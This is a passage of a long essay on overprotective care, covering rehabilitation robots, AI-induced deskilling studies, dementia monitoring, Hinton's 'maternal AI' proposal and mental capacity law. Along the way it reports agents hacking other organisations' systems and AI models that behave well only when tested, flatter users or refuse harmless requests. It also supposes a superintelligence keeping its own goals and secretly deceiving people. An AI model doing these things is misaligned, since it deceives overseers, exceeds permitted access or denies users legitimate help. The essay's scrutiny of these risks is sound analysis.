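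Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot with no measures against slacking, and the other used a robot that moved the wrists of passive patients. These results give good reason to think that a patient who does nothing gains little, but trials have not shown that moderately too much help does lasting damage. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* also notes that fixed guidance suits severely impaired patients, who might otherwise be unable to complete the movement.

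### Skill after help from AI

AI models can take over mental work in the same way, and researchers can find out what people learned by taking the AI away. "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports such a test with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with only their books and notes. Others used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, through either a plain chat interface or a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers.

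During practice, students with plain GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam that everyone took without AI, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17 percent lower than the students who had never had it, a pattern like that in Avorn and Langer's jigsaw experiment. The tutor's hints avoided this harm, but the tutor group did only about as well as the students who had practiced without AI, with no measurable gain in learning despite its higher practice scores.

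Teachers had also given the tutor the correct solutions, while plain GPT-4 got the problems right only about half the time, so wrong answers may explain part of the gap. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but this gives students less reason to check the work themselves. The students with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, so a survey of how helpful they found it would not have revealed the problem.

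A newer experiment had a similar result with adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete a task with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant later scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those without. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster at the task. Within that group, developers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious.

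In both experiments, people failed to acquire a skill. The best-known evidence that people can also lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy. In a study reported in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they performed without AI. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

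The doctors may have got used to waiting for the system to highlight a polyp. But the study compared results before and after AI was introduced, and the centres were much busier afterwards. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in the same length of time, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either the AI did not make up for the skill they had lost, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The study measured a drop serious enough that other hospitals should look for one, but it does not establish that AI caused the drop.

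### Trackers and home sensors

Most care technology monitors people rather than moving their limbs or answering their questions. The evidence on it also differs because researchers have mainly asked people what they thought of a device and less often measured its effects.

A GPS tracker lets a relative see where a person with dementia has gone. How much freedom it gives that person depends on what would happen without it. If a man's wife would otherwise lock the front door, a tracker may allow him to walk to the park. If he already goes there alone every morning, it gives him no new freedom and means that someone is watching him, though it may bring help sooner if he gets lost.

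In a Dutch pilot that Anne Margriet Pot and colleagues published in 2012, about half of the people with early dementia who tried a tracker said they felt freer and worried less when out alone. Tone Øderud and colleagues drew similar conclusions from more than 200 users in Norway. These reports are encouraging, but the studies had no comparison groups, and families who dislike tracking are unlikely to volunteer. In a 2007 Cochrane review, Dymphna Hermans and colleagues found no randomised trials of ways to manage wandering at home.

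Alistair Niemeijer and colleagues spent time in Dutch residential homes that used surveillance technology for people with dementia or intellectual disabilities. Some residents could go to parts of the building and grounds that staff had previously closed to them. Others got lost there, missed the company of staff, or resisted the devices because they felt stigmatised or disliked being watched. Residents may have less company in a home that unlocks its doors and relies on sensors, even if they have more space to move around.

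The strongest quantitative evidence on home monitoring comes from a trial that Robert Howard and colleagues reported in 2021. They randomly assigned 495 people with dementia in England to either a full package of assistive technology and remote monitoring or a basic set of devices, such as smoke detectors and a pendant alarm. The full package made no clear difference to how long people continued to live at home. Families often accept monitoring because they hope it will delay a move to a care home, so this result weakens one of the main arguments for tolerating it. Some devices may still help some people.

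The human rights report *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage* (Crowther and McGregor, 2022) warns that technology could reproduce the worst features of institutions in people's own homes. For example, a smart home might lock the door when somebody tries to leave at an unscheduled time. The title adapts a line from the British judge Lady Hale, who wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage" in a case about people who lived in comfortable homes but could not leave without permission. The report relies on interviews and legal argument, so it shows how technology could confine people but not how often it does.

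*Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (Huang, 2026) tested whether more intrusive systems make people feel less in charge. In an experiment, 233 participants considered descriptions of either light or intensive algorithmic care. Those given the intensive description felt less autonomous, more closely watched, and more as if the system were making decisions for them. A survey of 298 older people in communities with such services found the same pattern.

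Both parts of the study measured feelings. People in the experiment read about the system but did not live with it, and in the survey, people who already felt controlled may have judged the technology more intrusive. Among people who were better with digital technology, intensive care was less strongly linked to feeling that the system was deciding for them, but it was linked just as clearly to feeling watched. Teaching people to use the system may therefore help them keep making their own choices, but it may not make them feel less watched.

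### Safeguards in AI for people with cognitive impairment

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied older people who used generative AI for everyday matters such as health questions, reminders, memory exercises and company. Their interviews covered 45 people with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). They identified five kinds of safeguard in the systems these people used.

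Some systems limited what the AI would say. When a man asked if his dizziness was serious, the AI said that there were many possible causes and that he should contact a doctor. Some systems required another person's approval. One man could not change the time of a reminder until the system had recognised a second person's face. Others made users do some of the thinking. When a man had lost his medicine, the AI asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually worked out where it was. Companion programs ended long conversations and suggested doing something else. Systems also warned users about risks and recording, but one woman stopped what she was doing without fully understanding the warning.

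Caregivers mostly valued these measures, and Meng and colleagues conclude that the protective ones can be necessary for people with severe impairment. Almost all the people with mild impairment had complaints. The man who had asked about his dizziness did not want to consult his family about things he could decide himself, and said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The man with the reminder was tired of being asked questions when he only wanted to chat, and said that "this kind of care makes me suffocate". Another participant found that the safeguards had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people.

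The kind of decision mattered as well as the severity of the impairment. According to Meng and colleagues, the man with dizziness trusted the AI more because it would not diagnose him. He accepted its caution about a medical question it might have got wrong, but objected to its caution about decisions he could manage. A system that adjusted its safeguards only to his diagnosis would treat these two situations alike.

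The contrast between mild and severe cases also has a serious weakness, because all 22 people with mild impairment spoke for themselves, while the researchers learned about all 11 severe cases from relatives and doctors. The severe group may have seemed to complain less because the safeguards suited them, or because nobody heard their complaints. One caregiver said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." The woman might have been content, resigned or unable to object.

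Meng and colleagues offer several other explanations, including that people with severe impairment used the systems less, expected less from them, and often had a caregiver who pressed the buttons. They removed or qualified caregivers' claims about what the person felt. They also warn that a design could get better reviews from caregivers because it has discouraged the user from taking part. One man with moderate impairment said himself that he would once have been angry at getting so little information, but that his mind had slowed down and the amount was now "just right for me". His account is better evidence, though from only one person, that some people come to welcome simpler answers.

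All of these findings rely on what participants reported. Meng and colleagues did not count how many harmful mistakes the safeguards prevented or how often they blocked a sensible decision. They recommend that future studies combine interviews with direct observation and records of how people use the systems. Such records could show, for instance, whether a woman who never complains stops opening the app once it starts asking for her daughter's approval.

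They also suggest that systems give more direct guidance when a user seems tired and require less oversight when the user has consistently shown good judgement in minor decisions. This would apply assist-as-needed to decisions, where error is much harder to define. Emken and colleagues could measure a misplaced step in centimetres, but if a man ignores the AI's advice to rest and goes to see a friend, the system cannot measure in the same way whether he has made a mistake. If it counts every departure from its advice or his family's wishes as an error, it will increase its control each time he disagrees, much as staff in the Irish hospitals began to question patients' capacity when the patients objected to a nursing home.

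## Whether the comparison holds for an AI far more capable than people

A therapist can unstrap a patient from a rehabilitation robot, and a daughter can delete a reminder app. People might be unable to stop a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses them at nearly every mental task. Nobody can test what life under one would be like, so claims about it are conjecture, though evidence about human carers and current AI makes some of them more plausible than others.

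### Hinton's proposal

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. As Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton expects any capable AI agent to adopt the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control. He thinks companies' plan to keep such systems submissive will fail, because a superintelligence could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he did not know how to build maternal instincts into AI.

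Hinton has repeated the idea several times since. At a Toronto conference in 2026, he said that AI should care more about people than about itself and called this "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. In Tenerife in October 2026, he addressed the worry that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and delete the instinct to care. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he answered that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

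This argument is reasonable, since an agent would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. But an AI with a faulty instinct, such as being slightly too protective, would have the same reason to keep it.

Hinton's main concern is extinction, and he does not seem to want people treated like babies. He wrote on one of his Toronto slides that AI should want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". However, a baby has much less control than his comparison suggests. Her crying determines when her mother gets up, but she doesn't choose where the family lives, what she eats or who looks after her. People with that kind of control over an AI would have their needs met but make none of the important decisions.

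### LeCun, Li and other critics

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to achieve the objectives it is given, within built-in guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of LeCun's guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

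LeCun's subservient AI would unlock the door when a woman told it to. Hinton's motherly AI might refuse, since a mother does not obey her toddler. Hinton objects that a much smarter system would find ways around its guardrails. If it did, LeCun's design would lose the obedience that protects people's freedom.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, told CNN that the maternal comparison was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. Her position is the closest to Perske's. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she also argues that AI is a tool without values of its own. That description fits a reminder app, but it does not explain how people would stay in charge of a system that could outwit them. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI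 alignment company, preferred building collaborative relationships with AI to instilling human values in it.

A TechCentral.ie opinion piece (2026) calls Hinton's mother metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Hinton could partly answer this objection by saying "parent" instead, since fathers, grandparents and unrelated carers also undergo physiological changes when they actively look after babies. Developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes this evidence in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023) and concludes that people love others because they care for them, more than the reverse. An AI might also come to care through practice, but this is conjecture, and in animals the process depends on hormones that an AI does not have.

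### Care that builds up the other person

Gopnik's account of care partly answers the worry about overprotection. In her account, a carer helps another person pursue their goals while recognising that those goals differ from, and may conflict with, the carer's own. A parent turns a child who cannot make decisions into someone who can. People who look after someone old or ill have to balance that person's welfare against their autonomy. By this standard, a mother who does everything for a capable child is caring badly, however devoted she is. Hinton's proposal would be much more attractive if developers could build an AI that cared for people in this way.

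In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik herself applies the idea to AI the other way round, with humans as the carers and AI as the child. She suggests that raising children might teach developers how to produce an autonomous being that shares their values but can also change or reject them. A parent can be proud of a teenager who does that, but Hinton would worry about a superintelligence doing the same.

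In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, the writer Brian Christian argues that training AI increasingly resembles raising a child, and that AI may eventually look after people in turn (summarised in Rousse 2026, *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*). Developers first wrote rules for a machine's behaviour, then designed rewards, then had machines learn from demonstrations, and later from people's judgements of which result they preferred. Christian also thinks that a good carer must often act against what people immediately want, for the sake of their overall good.

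That is paternalism, and a nurse who fastens a restraint belt could give the same reason. Rousse narrows it using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. If a smoker has asked a friend to hide his cigarettes, she has a reason to refuse him one tonight that she wouldn't have if he were content to smoke. An AI that followed this rule would need evidence from the person's own words, not just a general theory of human flourishing, before overriding a request.

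*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) conjectures that care could develop without any built-in instinct. Its agents try to maximise their empowerment, roughly the range of futures they can bring about. They can often achieve more together than alone, so one agent might protect another's options to expand its own. This seems plausible among equals, but a superintelligence might gain very little from human help. Care in Gopnik's sense is more useful here because it expects nothing in return. An AI that only kept people's options open might also be overprotective. It might stop someone from climbing a mountain because the climb would add only a few options and a fatal fall would end them all.

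### Enfeeblement

Some AI safety researchers worry that people will become helpless even if AI never harms them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this enfeeblement in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that as machines take over more work, people could lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

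Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika included enfeeblement among eight speculative risks in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022). They suggested that organisations might hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, leaving people with few reasons to learn anything difficult. In this scenario, people would lose skills even though nobody was trying to protect them. If a company replaces its accountants to save money, their skills will fade just as they would under an overprotective carer.

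The evidence for enfeeblement covers only small parts of this story. Students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse in an exam without it, and Polish endoscopists may have become worse at finding growths unaided. Neither study involved a whole society, or a skill that everyone had lost. Institutions can also notice a loss and reverse it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The Academy could resume teaching it because other people still knew how to use a sextant.

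Rousse argues that Russell has missed the most serious loss, which is that people could keep their knowledge but lose the ability to care about anything. Rousse describes this ability as a set of skills that need practice, including committing oneself to a project or a person with no guarantee that it will work out. An AI that always recommends the best option and minimises risk could therefore leave people unable to take "meaningful risks".

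Rousse's philosophical argument extends Perske's developmental claim from cooking and bus journeys to marriage and vocation, but Rousse offers no experiment to support it. Researchers could test part of it by checking whether people who let an AI choose for them have more trouble later committing to their own decisions. Not all uncertainty is good practice, either. For example, a man who might be evicted next month is unlikely to gain any skill in caring from that uncertainty.

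### Perry's case against benevolent AI

Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, thinks developers should not try to build a benevolent guardian at all. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), she argues that the project gives AI a moral agency that belongs to people, and that it assumes human values are fixed and can be written down. In her view, preferences depend on a person's surroundings. Someone who keeps choosing abusive partners may sincerely say she wants to feel protected by somebody stronger, but getting that would harm her.

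Perry thinks the project reflects a belief that people are too stupid, evil or insane to decide their own future. She predicts that "protectionist" projects like this will reduce human agency, whatever their designers intend. She gives everyday examples, such as waiting behind a self-driving car that is too cautious to turn right at a red light, or asking ChatGPT about history and getting a patronising lecture.

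She would prefer AI that helps people think. In her example, a man called Jimmy comes home feeling terrible and writes to a chatbot diary. It asks him to name the feeling, recall five or six similar occasions, and look for what they have in common. It gives no advice. Over time, Jimmy may come to see the thought that he isn't worth people's time as a habit of mind rather than a fact.

Perry's anecdotes are from 2023 and show that cautious machines can be annoying, which is much less serious than a loss of agency. Her point about preferences is stronger, and the Pennhurst interviews give it some support. Residents had often said they were happy at Pennhurst, yet more of them liked their new homes than had liked Pennhurst. A guardian that relied on what they said before the move might have left them there. But the evidence also complicates Perry's argument, because a judge ordered the move.

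Perry's claim about contempt for people is too broad. A government that restricts access to smallpox does not have to believe that most people are stupid or evil, since one careless person could start an outbreak. Her alternative also depends on companies building only tools like Jimmy's diary, but they have already built agents that act for themselves. According to *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. Developers therefore have to decide how agents should treat people, even if Jimmy's diary would be a better product.

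### Blame and staff shortages

An AI might not have the fear of blame or the shortage of time that lead human carers to overprotect. It would have no job to lose and no angry family to face, and it could wait while a man buttoned his own shirt. If fear and haste are among the main causes of overprotection, such an AI could leave people freer than a kind nurse who fears blame.

Training could bring the same bias back. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to raise its score. If the score drops when somebody falls but not when somebody stays indoors needlessly, the system will tend to keep people indoors. Medicare's payment rule gave hospitals a similar incentive. This can happen even if the AI feels no fear, and the company that owns it may fear lawsuits when designing the score.

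Whether anyone would train a superintelligence so badly is conjecture, but developers have already made milder versions of the mistake. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. Developers have since reduced such refusals, which suggests they can correct this fault when users notice it and complain.

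Training can also err in the other direction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed training that used their thumbs-up ratings. Rousse complains that most current AI "caters" to people in this way, by satisfying immediate requests. A system trained for approval would let the woman walk to the garden but might not mention that the path was icy. To avoid both faults, developers would have to measure what happens to people over months, including what they learn to do and whether they later endorse the help they got.

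### Better judgement of risk

Machines might also misjudge dangers less often than carers do. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between human experts and statistical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology, and found that the rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. It is a reasonable guess that a superintelligence would do much better still.

A capable AI might also need to restrict people less. A nurse with ten patients cannot walk beside each of them, so she has to choose between their safety and their freedom. Staff tied residents to chairs partly for this reason. A robot that always stayed close enough to catch a patient who fell would largely remove the need to choose. This is the best reason to think that the history of human care is a poor guide to care by AI.

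Even a perfect forecast of a walk's dangers would not determine how much the walk is worth to the person taking it. A better forecaster also foresees more dangers. A duty of care covers foreseeable harm, which limits what the law can expect of a nurse, who can foresee only some harms. If an AI can foresee that a teenager's first love affair will end in misery, or that a new business will fail, the same duty could extend to nearly everything people do.

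Forecasting also raises a problem for Perske's principle. The later wording attributed to him assumes that nobody knows beforehand whether the person can succeed, but an AI might know. It could tell a man that his business has a 3 percent chance of succeeding and let him try, which respects him but may discourage him. Or it could say nothing and secretly prevent the worst outcomes, much as the leaders of the Stockholm clubs pretended to be "called away", though the AI's deception might last a lifetime rather than an evening. Hidden protection could satisfy the developmental claim, because people would still learn from their mistakes. It fits the claim about dignity badly, because people would be wrong to believe they were running a risk.

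### If nobody needs to be competent

Losing strength during bed rest harmed Dorothy Twigg because she had to go home and look after herself. Someone who will always have a tireless and capable helper might never need that strength. If AI made human competence unnecessary for survival, one practical argument against overprotection would become much weaker.

People would still need some competence of their own because help can stop, as it did when the robot in the simplified model broke down. A superintelligence might rarely break down, but its owners could change or withdraw it. People would also need some competence to tell whether the AI was looking after them well. A patient who knows no medicine can notice that she feels worse, but she may not realize that a different treatment would have cured her.

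Suppose an AI's help never stops and is always good. In 2024, Elon Musk asked whether life would have meaning if computers and robots could do everything better than people (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*). Chess is somewhat reassuring, because millions of people still study and play it for enjoyment even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But they chose chess as a pastime, and the same may not be true for a surgeon or carpenter whose skill mattered partly because others needed it.

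Lottery winners provide some evidence about how people fare when they need to earn less. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied Swedish winners and reported in 2020 that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Chance decided who won, so the comparison is unusually good. It counts against the idea that people do badly without the need to earn a living. However, most winners kept working, and they lived among people who still needed one another's work. Nobody has studied a society in which no adult's skill is needed.

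Perske's claim about dignity applies even when a skill is not useful. A machine could make a 90-year-old woman's tea faster than she can, but if her wish to make it herself counts in a care home, it should count just as much in a house run by a superintelligence. People who value competence only as a means to safety will disagree, and no experiment could settle the dispute.

### A guardian with nobody outside

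Many of the people who reformed care came from outside the institutions, including judges, members of Congress and disabled people themselves. Similarly, a court can take a child away from a dangerous mother, and neighbours, teachers and doctors may notice when something is wrong. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". If one AI mother looked after everyone, there might be no outsiders to step in, because the judges and neighbours would be in its care too.

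Reform also depended on comparing nursing homes. Researchers learned that homes could manage with few restraints because some already did. Gopnik argues that care is local and hard to extend beyond a village. An AI could give everyone close attention by running a separate copy for each person. But if all the copies shared one mistaken idea of safety, there would be no residents living without it to compare against, and nobody could see what effect it had.

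Insiders sometimes reform their own institutions. Bank-Mikkelsen helped change the practices of the Danish service he ran, though he answered to a parliament. An AI that cared about people in Gopnik's sense might look for evidence of its own mistakes more eagerly than a hospital manager would. Hinton also imagines many AI systems, with the caring ones protecting people from the rogue ones. They could perhaps check one another, though systems trained in similar ways could share the same fault. These possibilities for AI are conjecture, as is the fear of a single guardian that no one can challenge.

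Testing an AI before giving it such power might not reveal the fault. In Tenerife, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. An AI that detects it is being tested could behave well until the test ends. In 2026 Li called for independent and public bodies to help evaluate AI, as the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *AI教母李飛飛 加入減速論戰*. Such evaluation is much easier to arrange while people can still understand the AI and switch it off.

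### Risks that everyone shares

If a care home resident falls on the way to the garden, the harm to her may be permanent, but other residents can still decide whether to go out. An engineered pandemic could kill people who never accepted any risk, and a bad enough one would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Care homes had already faced the problem of danger to others, on a smaller scale, during lockdown.

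Risks that are tiny for each person can be large for everyone together. Suppose that a million people have equipment that could make a deadly virus, and that each has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of releasing one. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − 0.00000001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why even a careful person's right to a fair share of ordinary risk cannot include a right to this equipment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument much further in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He argued that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, civilization might survive only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance, and he described a system in which everyone wears a monitoring device.

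The strongest case for a powerful AI guardian is preventing engineered pandemics, since human police could not watch everyone and an AI perhaps could. But that danger justifies only the protection needed to prevent it. Many companies that make synthetic DNA already screen orders for dangerous sequences, which does not restrict anybody who wants to climb a mountain or live alone. Preventing pandemics would give a guardian no reason to forbid either. Only evidence that such narrow measures had failed or were about to fail would justify broader surveillance.

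Handing control to an AI may also be irreversible. If the AI turns out to be overprotective and people cannot take back power, they could remain overprotected for as long as humanity lasts. If the risk of permanent harm justifies extreme caution about viruses, it also justifies extreme caution about handing control to an AI.

### Whether people with disabilities and children are fair comparisons

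Comparing humanity under a superintelligence to people with intellectual disabilities could insult those people, because it implies that a disability is a step down on a scale of intelligence and that anyone lower on the scale needs a keeper. Perske argued nearly the opposite, that carers underestimated the people they looked after. A superintelligence might judge human abilities quite accurately and still be far more capable than people, in which case the argument for leaving them free would rest on their dignity.

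The comparison also leaves out what disabled people share with their carers. A nurse and a resident have similar bodies and fears, and the nurse may one day need care herself. She can ask herself how she would feel in a restraint belt. An AI could know a great deal about that feeling without ever being at risk of restraint itself.

Children are a poor match for a different reason. Parents may override a three-year-old because the child will later be able to decide. Adults facing a superintelligence have already grown up and would not outgrow its care, as Hinton concedes with his phrase "rather limited potential", so the usual justification for treating someone as a child would not apply to them. Care home residents are a closer match because they are adults who have run their own lives and will probably not catch up with their carers. But most of them need help because of poor health, whereas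 a healthy 40-year-old would need it only because the AI was more capable.

The social model of disability offers one way to make the comparison without ranking anybody. The model, named by the British sociologist Michael Oliver in 1983, holds that people are disabled largely by the way others arrange the world. A man in a wheelchair, for example, can enter a building with a ramp but not one with only steps. If AI systems came to negotiate contracts, trade and make laws faster than anyone could follow, healthy adults would be disabled in the same way. A guardian could act for them, but people could also insist on arrangements that let them act for themselves, such as contracts that a person has time to read.

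## Safeguards that care systems adopted, and what they would require of an AI caretaker

Some of the arrangements that could let adults keep acting for themselves under a powerful AI already exist for people in care. Perske's article left open who decides whether a risk is prudent and what happens when a person and a carer disagree. Legislatures and courts have since written rules on both questions.

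### England's five principles

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, contains five principles:

1. Carers must assume that a person has decision-making capacity unless somebody establishes that they lack it.
2. Carers may not treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help, without success.
3. Carers may not treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".
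4. Anything that others do or decide for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose in a way that restricts the person's rights and freedom less.

The burden of proof is on the carer, so a man of 90 who wants to keep using his ladder does not have to pass a test first. If he turns out to lack capacity for that decision, others may overrule him, but his wishes, feelings and values still count in deciding what is in his best interests.

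Under the principle about unwise decisions, a carer may not treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity, but may treat it as a reason to look more closely. If a careful woman starts giving her savings to strangers, her family may reasonably ask what has changed. People often shorten the principle to "a right to make unwise decisions". Adults with capacity do have that freedom, because nobody else has authority to decide for them, but the principle itself is about what counts as evidence of incapacity.

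### Safer but miserable

In August 2007, six weeks before the main parts of the Act took effect, the High Court judge James Munby gave the best-known defence of risk in English law. In *Local Authority X v MM and Another; re MM (An Adult)* (2007), he accepted that physical safety should often but not always come first, and asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?"

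The case was harder than the quotation suggests. According to Bartlett's *Capacity, Best Interests and Sex*, MM had schizophrenia and a moderate learning disability. She had been with her partner, KM, for about 15 years. He had been violent to her, and she had slept rough with him and gone without her medication. Munby found that she could consent to sex but could not decide where to live or whom to see. The local authority had first proposed to let the couple meet once a month, under supervision, for up to two hours. Munby ordered at least four unsupervised hours a week and told the authority to arrange a place, such as a hotel room, where the couple could continue their sexual relationship. He also ruled that MM must continue to live apart from KM, although she wanted to live with him.

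The authority had housed MM somewhere that KM could not visit, so it had to use the hotel room to restore part of what it had taken away.

Bartlett objected to a different part of the judgment, Munby's view that a person who does not believe information cannot really understand or weigh it. Parliament had left belief out of the Act's test. Bartlett gave the example of a patient who is an experienced consultant and disagrees with a junior colleague's diagnosis. He also warned that a finding of "lack of belief" could disguise a loss of trust between a person and her carers.

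### Whether anyone may decide for another adult

The English Act allows other people to make decisions on behalf of someone who lacks mental capacity. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) calls these substitute decisions into question. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to provide the support they may need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to make legally recognised decisions, such as signing a lease. In most countries, a person found unable to understand or weigh a decision can lose some of that standing.

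In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the Convention read Article 12 strictly. It told states to abolish substitute decision-making and develop supported decision-making, which means helping people make their own decisions instead of deciding for them. If real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's interests. When Australia ratified the Convention in 2008, it had declared that it understood the text to allow substitute decisions as a last resort. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's reading would deprive some people of treatment they needed.

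The two sides mostly agree about an unconscious man who needs surgery, because somebody has to decide and both would ask what he would have wanted. They disagree much more about a woman with delirium who pulls out her drip because she thinks it contains poison. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes her present preference from her will, the values she has held for years. If she has always wanted to live, a nurse who replaces the drip respects her will. An opponent could answer that carers will always find some lifelong value to justify what they already planned to do.

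An absolute ban seems wrong in the case of the delirious woman, who would probably thank the nurse a week later. The committee's argument is much stronger against lasting guardianship, which may take away a person's right to decide everything from surgery to haircuts. Peru abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018.

### Australia's right to take risks

Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, in force since 1 November 2025, comes closest to Perske's own idea. Its statement of rights includes the right to make decisions about one's own life, to have support in making them, and to take personal risks, including for quality of life, social participation and intimate relationships.

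English law protects risky choices mainly by making it hard to declare somebody incapable. The Australian right covers everyone who receives funded aged care, whether or not anybody doubts their capacity. Nobody can go to court to enforce the statement of rights, though a resident whose home refuses to let her out can complain to a commissioner. The Act is too new for there to be good evidence of its effects. From 2019, Australian quality standards already required providers to support people in taking risks, so the Act may have made less difference to residents' daily lives than the change in the law suggests.

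### Whether the rules changed practice

A House of Lords committee reviewed the English Act in 2014. Bartlett (2014), in *Good Act, Poor Implementation*, reports that the committee received 216 submissions and heard more than 40 witnesses. Most supported the Act's principles, but the practice they described was poor. Lee (2015), in *Legal masterclass the Mental Capacity Act*, quotes the committee's conclusion that many people treated the Act as "an optional add-on", and that paternalism in health care and risk aversion in social care had stopped it from taking hold.

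Bartlett, who advised the committee, adds that staff tended to assess capacity when they saw a risk or when a person became obstructive or violent. Staff often gave "best interests" its everyday meaning and ignored the procedure in the Act, and this could shut out relatives who challenged them. The committee found little evidence of supported decision-making, although the Act requires carers to help people decide before concluding that they can't.

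People angry about a law have more reason to write to Parliament, so submissions are not a random sample. Nobody had monitored practice systematically either, so the committee could conclude that practice was poor but could not tell whether it had improved since 2007. HM Government's *Valuing every voice, respecting every right* welcomed the report. The government later set up a forum to promote the Act, but not the independent oversight body the committee had wanted.

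Knowledge of the Act is still patchy. Arrowsmith and Catherall's *Self-neglect and capacity* reports that, in the care regulator's recent assessments of English local authorities, an average of only 37 percent of staff had completed training on the Act, and in some authorities the figure was below 20 percent. Authorities where nearly everyone had trained did better at assessing capacity, though training may not be the reason, since well-run authorities are likely to be good at both. *Mental capacity myths* (2025), from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, points out that researchers still need to find out how the Act has affected the people who use services.

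Supported decision-making has mostly been tested in small pilots. One ran in South Australia from 2010 to 2012. About two dozen people each chose a supporter and agreed on how that person would help, and participants reported more confidence in their decisions. The pilot had no comparison group, and people who volunteer for such a project probably already have somebody they trust.

Psychiatry has better evidence on a related kind of support. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues ran a French trial with 394 people who had a serious mental illness and a recent compulsory admission to hospital. Half were offered a peer worker, someone who had experienced mental illness, to help them write down what they would want in a future crisis. Over the next year, 27 percent of that group had another compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the others. An earlier English trial of crisis plans, with 569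 patients, found no significant difference in compulsory admissions. A written plan probably helps only if the person likes it and the clinicians follow it. We can't learn much about dementia from either trial, because a person with dementia may never again be well enough to write a new plan.

### Deaths that staff put down to lifestyle choice

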